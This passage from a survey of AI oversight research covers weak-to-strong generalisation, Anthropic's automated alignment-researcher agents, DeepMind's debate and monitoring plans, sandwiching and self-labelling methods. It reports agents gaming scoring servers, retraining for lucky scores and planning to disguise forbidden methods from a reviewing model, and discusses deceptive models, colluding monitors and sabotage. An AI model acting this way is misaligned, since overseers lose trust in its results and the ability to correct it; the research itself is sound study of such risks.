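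The student gets this encouragement whether or not it is right, so the method should help most when the student knows much more than the supervisor. As expected, it produced large gains across wide gaps in model size but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. Burns and colleagues also set the threshold between "true" and "false" so that exactly half of each batch counted as true, to match their datasets. That adjustment is practical only for tasks with a few fixed answers. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the confidence method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

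For chess, the researchers trained a slightly larger model on the smallest one's labels, used that model to label puzzles for a larger one, and continued up to the largest student. The gap between models at each step was small enough for plain fine-tuning to work. This resembles the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues later analysed, but here each model provides labels for the next instead of checking for misbehaviour. The same procedure gave only small improvements on the text questions and none on the preference data. Even on chess, some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

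The preference results improved when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, without being told which answers people had liked. Burns and colleagues reached a PGR of 0.3 to 0.4 by also stopping training when the student was most accurate. They called this early stopping cheating, because finding that point requires the correct answers.

### Errors that are easy to copy

The student in these experiments improved at first and then often got worse as training continued, because it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones, as they do with human graders. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the labels were equally accurate but came from a supervisor built to make errors the student could easily reproduce, the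 student barely improved on them.

They also tried an extreme version in which they ended every question with a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion and asking what the student thought. The student could then copy its supervisor just by reading the question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

This matters because the main experiments may have made it unusually hard for students to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students reproduced fewer of them than smaller students did, apparently because large language models are trained on little that would help them predict a small model's mistakes. Much of their training data is human writing, which teaches them to predict people. A superhuman model might therefore learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give, including the mistakes. Burns and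 colleagues name this as one of the two main weaknesses in their analogy.

The other is that people had probably discussed many of the test questions online. A student may do well on a science question because it saw something similar in pretraining, but no web page will contain an answer that only a superhuman system could work out. Burns and colleagues addressed part of this worry with image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an older image classifier, AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The larger of two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can thus bring out knowledge that a model never saw written down as answers, though recognising objects is still easy for people.

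Their wider plan for using the method rests on further assumptions that they say still need testing. One is that a pretrained model has no long-term goals of its own and so is not already deceiving its trainers. A model with such goals could learn what the labels meant and still choose when to act on them. Another assumption is that the first AI systems able to do alignment research will be only moderately superhuman.

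Later theoretical work supports both the hope that a student can outperform its weak supervisor and the worry that the supervisor's errors will limit it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simplified model that pretraining can place the student close enough to the right solution for weak labels to improve it further, until the supervisor's bias prevents more progress. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also derives a lower bound on the student's error that depends partly on the weak model's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends using a more accurate supervisor and training less on its labels. All three papers make assumptions that greatly simplify real language models, but their results agree with what Burns and colleagues saw during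 training.

### Nine agents take up the problem

Unlike most alignment problems, weak-to-strong supervision has a single number to improve, so a computer can score each attempt. Researchers at Anthropic used this to test whether AI agents could do the research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results from nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the problem.

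The supervisor and student were small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The student had to predict which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents started with the code for those methods. Each could run experiments in its own isolated workspace, share findings on a forum, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Within five days they reached 0.97. The nine agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

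The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using the student's internal activity or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human score. Requiring a fixed sequence of research steps also hurt their results, because the agents had to start full training runs before trying a quick test of the idea.

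The most successful methods made heavy use of what the student already knew. One that scored 0.93 worked as follows:

1. Show the student each pair of answers in both orders, and search its internal activity for a pattern that separates the better answer from the worse.
2. Use the supervisor's labels to decide which end of that pattern means "better".
3. Train mainly on examples where the pattern and the supervisor agree.
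4. Make small random changes to the student's parameters, and favour those that make its choices more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places.
5. Repeat the process 16 times and combine the results.

Another method, which scored 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor would be wrong on each kind of example and corrected its labels accordingly. Suppose the student on its own gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B and is right only 60% of the time on similar examples. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73%, so A remains more likely. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 31%. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its new predictions then help correct them again.

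The comparison with the human researchers was uneven. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked to the server that held the test answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test set. Part of the 0.97 may therefore reflect a good fit to that particular test.

### What happened on other tasks

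The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They adjusted settings but left the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

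Wen and colleagues used the label-correcting method to train Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, on data about which chat answers people found helpful. The model gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it was the one that had scored 0.78. The highest-scoring methods therefore remain untested at that scale.

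The label-correcting method relies on the student's initial preferences, and Sonnet 4's were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, by making the model choose A or B at once. Letting it reason first might have produced a clearer signal, but they did not try this. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gave the failed transfer as much prominence as the original success. One trial of one method is too little to show that the approach fails on large models, but it shows that a high score on small ones may not carry over.

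The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score best.

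Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such hacks. But none of the researchers had predicted the hacks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The model that learned to pass a hurried student's tests showed the same problem, but here the agents were gaming a measure of alignment research.

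### How much a high PGR can tell

With a PGR of 0.97 on the Qwen pair, the student did almost as well with a weak supervisor's labels as it would have with ground-truth labels. This is good evidence that a small model can hold knowledge its supervisor lacks, and that researchers can bring out nearly all of it without training the model on ground-truth labels. Before the agents' work, the best human attempt on the same data had recovered less than a quarter of the performance gap.

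PGR is less informative about how accurate the student is. In Burns and colleagues' image experiment, the smaller student had a PGR of 0.58 and an accuracy of 60.7%, while the larger one had a PGR of 0.42 and an accuracy of 64.2%. The smaller student's PGR was higher because its ceiling was lower. A student with a PGR near 1 can also make many mistakes. If the ceiling is 75%, a student that reaches it still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and the average doesn't show whether those are trivial questions or the ones that matter most for safety.

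Calculating a PGR also requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student. Developers supervising a superhuman model on work they cannot check would not have those answers, so they would have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and then trust it on the others. The results on mathematics, coding and Sonnet 4, which ranged from near-complete recovery to harm, are more informative here than the 0.97 because they show how a method performs outside the setting in which researchers selected it.

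Neither small model had any apparent reason to resist the training. A misaligned student might understand the intended task perfectly but give the right answers only while it expected someone to check them. A high PGR would not distinguish it from an aligned student, so monitoring and other safeguards would have to catch a student that hid its aims.

### From one score to ten alignment failures

Anthropic hoped that a method that worked across many domains could eventually help train agents for research that is harder to score. The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had agents work directly on repairing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed ways to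 train a small open model. The rules barred them from copying behaviour from a more capable model.

The measure resembles PGR, but its upper limit is a perfect score on a public test instead of the score of a well-supervised model. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another would score √(0.8 × 0.05), or 20%, instead of the ordinary average of 42.5%.

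For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A check on general abilities was meant to rule out methods that made a model safer by making it less useful, but it could detect only large losses. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five, but the methods still passed because these drops were within the margin of error.

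Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, allowing them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' best method, which scored only 20% better. Giving the agents a researcher's idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

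Another experiment came closer to the situation that weak-to-strong research aims to prepare for. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had used that same audit to improve its data, and the difference in capability was small (156 against 158 on an index that combines many tests). Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

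After cheating turned up in the earlier study, the researchers had a monitor model read the agents' full records, including their chains of thought. It found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of them, the agent trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some agents planned to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from a detected attempt. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

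## Google DeepMind: amplified oversight and monitoring

Google DeepMind has a different priority from the weak-to-strong researchers. In the company's April 2025 research plan, Shah and colleagues write that they are more hopeful about improving the training signal through debate than about controlling what a model learns from a flawed signal. Their first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intended, and their second is to limit the harm if that training fails.

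### From training to containment

The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues identify four sources of severe harm: people misusing the system, misalignment, honest mistakes by the system, and interactions among many people and AI systems in which no single party is at fault. They focus on misuse and misalignment, and the two lines of defence address misalignment.

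The first line has three parts. Amplified oversight provides accurate judgements of the model's outputs, training uses those judgements to change the model, and robust training involves finding unusual situations in which the model would still behave badly. For example, a model might write safe code in every training exercise but sabotage code once it sees convincing evidence that people are really using it. Developers can search for such situations themselves or have other AI systems generate them, then train the model to behave well in each.

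This works only for situations that developers can create. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a mathematical problem that its developers cannot solve, if it could easily check that solution. One possible remedy is to alter the model's internal activity to mimic having seen the solution, and train it in that state.

The second line combines monitoring with computer security. Developers can run an agent in a sealed environment and give it only the access its task requires. A coding agent might be allowed to read the whole internet but write to only a few approved sites, a limit that would be impractical for a human programmer. Checking every action carefully would take too many resources, so a lightweight monitor would screen everything and pass suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors. The most capable monitors could use amplified oversight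 methods such as debate.

Blocking a dangerous action may still leave a dangerous situation. If a monitor stops an AI driver from steering into a wall, something else has to steer the car. Shah and colleagues point out that the replacement may be less capable and unable to handle the situation the first system created. A misaligned agent could also deliberately make itself indispensable, so they suggest regular drills in which the replacement takes over.

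### What each line learns from the other

When a monitor flags a possible training failure, developers can investigate it and use what they find to improve the training tasks and the judge that grades the model's work. Better oversight helps monitoring too, because a judge that can grade difficult work in training can also assess difficult cases once the model is in use.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a model from the previous generation, if it is already aligned, could judge the next one. This approach fits the first line of defence but is a poor basis for the second, which has to work even if earlier training failed. A misaligned judge could collude with the model it watches by staying silent. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that the whole system breaks down if a monitor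 protects the model it is supposed to check.

One way to test for collusion is to take a real record of a model's work, alter it slightly so that it contains misbehaviour, and see whether the judge reports it. To protect another model, a judge has to leave almost every attempt at misbehaviour unreported. If it had an independent 50% chance of missing each attempt, it would miss five in a row about 3% of the time. The test can fail if the two models coordinate on a signal that the altered records lack. Paraphrasing the model's output and removing irrelevant details before the judge reads it would make such signals harder to send.

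Korbak and colleagues warn that developers may end up favouring models whose cheating a monitor misses. This warning also applies when developers use monitoring results to choose between versions of a model. Shah and colleagues expect the effect to be minor and the safety benefits to outweigh it. Neither group bases its position on a measurement of how strong the effect is in a real development programme.

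Both lines can support a safety case. A developer could argue that training gave the model the right incentives, or that monitors would catch harmful behaviour in time. Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that Google DeepMind would probably rely on the monitoring argument for its Gemini models in the medium term.

### Five assumptions

The plan makes five assumptions about how AI will develop:

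| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using broadly the same methods | Safety measures should fit into current training and deployment |
| Nothing limits AI systems to human ability | People will need AI help to judge them |
| Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Developers must be able to adopt the measures at short notice |
| AI systems may speed up AI research | People may have little time to react, so AI may have to do more of the safety work |
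| Ability will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind it | Developers can test their measures on each generation and correct them for the next |

The assumption of gradual progress matters most for the experiments. If a new model were suddenly far more capable than the last, tests on the last one would reveal little about it. Shah told Wiblin that such a jump seems unlikely. But he also said that a model's tendency to misbehave can change considerably between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Tests on today's models are therefore better evidence of what the next ones will be able to do than of how they will behave.

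### Judging one answer at a time

Shah and colleagues' standard for amplified oversight is the feedback that a fully informed person with unlimited time to reflect would give on a single input and output. Even if feedback met this standard on every training example, it would not guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the plan also needs robust training. Some good decisions may also have no explanation short enough to put into words, for instance if a model has learned a subtle statistical pattern from a huge dataset. A debater would then have no argument to offer the judge.

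Google DeepMind chose to focus on debate partly because researchers can study its theory before superhuman systems exist. Through that theory, researchers have found several ways a debater might cheat, such as calling a claim true in one line of argument and false in another. Earlier researchers proposed addressing this with cross-examination, in which the opponent can ask about the claim to a version of the debater that has no memory of the current argument. A contradictory answer counts against the debater.

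Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a claim into 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent can only guess where to attack. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a new version, prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives each step a probability of being true. If the opponent gives every step 99% and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%, so it can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents this. This theoretical progress doesn't show that real models or human judges would play the game well.

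### Nine tasks and four judges

Most early experiments on debate used stories that the judge could not read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave each question two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

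The judge either answered alone, questioned a consultant or read a three-round debate. In tasks based on a text, the researchers also tried giving the judge the text.

| Type of task | What the judge could see | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text (three tasks) | The question, plus verified quotations from the debaters | More accurate | More accurate, except with Gemma 7B |
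| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge (five tasks) | Everything the debaters could see | More accurate | Better with GPT-3.5, no significant difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse with the other two |
| University-level questions with images (one task) | Everything the debaters could see | More accurate | No significant difference |

On the text-based tasks, every judge did best when it read the text directly. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges for the mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, because both were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. With those two judges, debate helped slightly or not at all. Outperforming consultancy is easy, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

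Wrong verdicts often seem to have come from the judge's own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. They suggest training judges to evaluate debates, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly.

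They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. It chose correctly on 84% of the mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. A judge that always agreed with it would also score 84% but would never catch a mistake. A single consultant was about equally likely to convince judges whether it was right or wrong. Compared with a single consultant, debate made judges slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had not.

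Such a trade can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. As a hypothetical example, if debate lowered accuracy by 5 points on the 84% of questions the model got right and raised it by 30 points on the other 16%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.6 points. Catching more of the model's mistakes would still be valuable in training.

Other results were less encouraging for debate as a training method. Neither extra rounds nor choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference. More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, a weaker effect than Khan and colleagues had found. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges. They also did not train the debaters, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model learns to win.

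According to Shah and Farquhar, the oversight team was spending most of its effort on debate experiments by July 2026 but had not yet published them. The lower rate of reward hacking in Kenton's 2026 study of debate training is encouraging, but most of the public case for making debate central to the programme still comes from theory and from models not trained to debate.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

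Google DeepMind has also studied a simpler form of amplified oversight that uses AI for the judgements it makes well and people for the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web, collected quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

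The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human raters. Sending those sentences to the human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the total.

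The researchers then tried nine ways of giving people AI help on the difficult sentences. Showing raters only search results and quotations raised the average rater's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases, much like a one-round debate, avoided this over-reliance but didn't make raters more accurate.

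The combined system reached 91.3% when several raters voted with quotations to help them. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and quotations no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the help to their raters' skill. The combined system might also do somewhat worse on new sentences, because its 62% cut-off was among the best-performing ones on the sentences used to test it.

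A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found it much harder to combine people and AI successfully. The study, led by Rishub Jain, now at Sampura Research, used 416 human raters and 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an Anthropic Sonnet model 65.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

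None of the tested rules for deciding which source to trust consistently came close to that. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and answer sources. Even with the best rule for each, the combined system averaged 0.3 points below the better of its two sources.

AI help also made people less useful as a check on the model. When raters saw up to three of the model's answers, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions the model got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second form of help, in which the model split each question into smaller tasks and filled in many of the answers, had a similar effect. The study did not isolate the effect of assistance as a controlled experiment would, and it did not test the quotations-only help that had worked in 2025. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that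 the fact-checking gains will carry over to other kinds of oversight.

### A team moving into production

Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the main group at Google DeepMind that works on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Shah and Farquhar describe seven areas of work:

- **Amplified oversight** covers debate, AI help for human raters and related training methods.
- **Agent control and monitorability** covers monitors for AI agents and research on how informative a model's written reasoning is.
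- **Deep alignment** tries to improve the behaviour of current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to later systems.
- **Language model interpretability** studies models' internal activity, including activation probes for detecting misuse.
- **Alignment evaluations** test, among other things, whether a model would sabotage its work.
- **Frontier safety** assesses severe risks under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, with many other teams at Google.
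- **Causal alignment** develops theory about what experiments can reveal of an agent's beliefs and goals.

*Google Deepmind*, an undated outside directory, divides the company's safety work differently from Shah and Farquhar. It lists an engineering group for automated alignment research and separate groups for mitigations and loss of control. The two lists need not conflict, since Shah and Farquhar describe research areas rather than reporting lines.

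The team used to avoid the everyday problems of current Gemini models, which took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. Shah and Farquhar say it now expects current models to resemble the systems that will substantially speed up AI research, so it puts more effort into getting safety work into Google's products. It helped add probes to Gemini's defences against misuse and worked with Google's security teams on monitors for internal agents. It has also built tests from real situations in which a model has an opportunity for sabotage, and studied the practical difficulties of monitoring with the UK AI Security Institute.

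Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a 2025 training method, takes a different approach from debate. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to write weak tests, because its code will then pass them. Under MONA, the code's later success doesn't add to the reward for writing the tests. An overseer instead rewards the tests according to how useful they look, so the agent gains nothing by planning ahead to exploit them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way may miss good long-term strategies whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee.

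In June 2026 Google DeepMind published the "AI Control Roadmap", a plan that treats the company's own agents as potential insider threats. The plan develops the second line of defence, and Shah told Axios that alignment remains the first. The company calls it version 0.1 and hopes to make it part of the Frontier Safety Framework once it matures, according to Kahn (2026) in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*.

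By then, the company had used a prototype monitor to analyse about a million coding tasks. Kahn reports that most of the events it flagged came from agents misunderstanding instructions or being too eager to reach a user's goal. Such findings can help developers correct ordinary faults in training, but they are weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an agent trying to avoid detection.

### The cost of safety measures

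When the 2025 plan appeared, one commentator praised it but argued that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on good plans than on whether the company's leaders would accept moderately costly measures. The commentator thought the same was true of Anthropic.

Shah explained the obstacle differently in the interview with Wiblin, though he was not replying directly to that criticism. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, following instructions and working in many languages. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of them, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update. Shah said his team already knew many useful things to do and increasingly needed people to implement them. He also argued that the company does care about safety, since it pays for a team it had no obligation to create.

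The two explanations are compatible. Technical constraints limit how quickly engineers can make changes, but leaders decide how many engineers work on safety, how long a release can wait and how much performance to give up. The 2025 plan favours measures that fit easily into existing development. Probes and monitors for internal agents show that the company will do difficult engineering for safety, but they don't require it to make Gemini less capable. Delaying a release or accepting lower performance would be stronger evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety, but the July 2026 summary describes neither. Shah did tell Wiblin that the company tests models for present-day harms, such as incitement to violence, before every launch and will not release a model if the results are bad enough.

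Shah opposed firm public commitments to particular safety measures because the best measures change. A few years earlier, some researchers had wanted to add more alignment research to training data so that models could help with it. Many now prefer to remove it, partly so that a misaligned model will know less about the safeguards around it. This is a good argument against fixing technical details in advance, but it is less persuasive against promising a result, such as a maximum level of risk. Without some kind of promise, outsiders have little to hold the company to when a safety measure becomes expensive. Shah would rather build up expert oversight of AI companies.

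## Anthropic: oversight research and the safeguards teams

Anthropic spreads oversight and monitoring across separate teams. Its alignment researchers study how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, and they audit new models before release. Its safeguards researchers develop monitors that run while customers use Claude.

### Sandwiching

Oversight methods are for models that outperform people, but a researcher testing one needs somebody who can tell whether it worked. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out a design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which the model's ability falls between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The experiment then has four steps:

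1. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it or retrain it, but they may not use any help from experts, including written material.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
3. Experts check the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers improve the oversight method and try again.

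Medical advice is the standard illustration. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed posts. The test is whether people with no medical training can get only sound advice from it without asking a doctor. If they succeeded on the first attempt, across many tasks, researchers would have some reason to trust the method where no expert exists.

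The first experiment simplified the full design. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, the story questions that the NYU debate studies also used. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

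| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone because they questioned its answers. On exam questions, some participants asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistent answers. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and checked it against the text. In Shi and colleagues' later study, people gained nothing from seeing a model's answers, so being able to question the model may matter.

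Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because these two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model on their own. Excluding them also made it harder to spot cases in which the model's help was useless. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no one supervising a superhuman system could do. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models, but that simply chatting with a model was not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

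### Training on a model's own labels

By 2025 Anthropic researchers were testing whether they could train models without human supervision. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their premise was that training only has to bring out what a pretrained model already knows. OpenAI's weak-to-strong study, which team members Collin Burns and Jan Leike had worked on, had a similar premise.

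Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each candidate set a score:

U = α × P − I

P measures mutual predictability. The algorithm hides each label in turn, uses the model to compute the probability of that label given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematical problem that are both marked true. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Without I, the algorithm could mark everything true, which would make every label easy to predict.

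For example, the statements to label might be that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. There are four ways to label them without contradiction. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, each helps the model predict the other, because both fit its idea of harmlessness. Labels that favour honesty and cheating predict each other poorly and score lower.

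A real dataset has too many possible label combinations to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step it chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, then repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The probability of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points is 61% when T is 10 and less than 1% when T is 1. The search can therefore recover from a bad start early on, and rarely accepts large drops in score later.

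| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People scored only 60% at guessing bloggers' gender from their posts, so ICM supplied better supervision on that task than people could have. The researchers chose the task for this reason, not because they wanted models to guess gender.

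Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on the commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they do not show which assistant people would prefer.

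ICM cannot find a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at predicting that judge's choices. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their June 2025 summary, adds that the original algorithm could not handle long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once. The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment used a variant designed to avoid this limit. People using ICM would still have to write down the principles they want a model to follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

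*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such methods can work. A model trained on only a few labels can fit them exactly and still learn the wrong rule. Favouring coherent behaviour guards against this because it favours the rule that is simplest to describe under the pretrained model. The analysis covers debate as well as ICM. It assumes that the pretrained model is the best available guide to what is likely, but a widely repeated error can also be likely under that model.

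### When another pattern is easier to find than truth

A model that labels data by looking for a coherent pattern may find a pattern other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested for this with prompting methods and activation probes in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Most of the methods used no labels. The researchers also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a model on easy questions with known answers in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly. The lead researchers belonged to the Anthropic Fellows Program and to MATS, a separate research programme.

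The researchers first tested the methods by adding a distracting feature. They gave the models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, with a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the researchers asked the models whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

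A second problem arises when almost all the training examples are of one kind, as they would be for a monitor that looks for rare attacks. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on an easy dataset of number comparisons, which the imbalance could not affect. It scored 0.87 with a large Llama model but only 0.67 with a small one.

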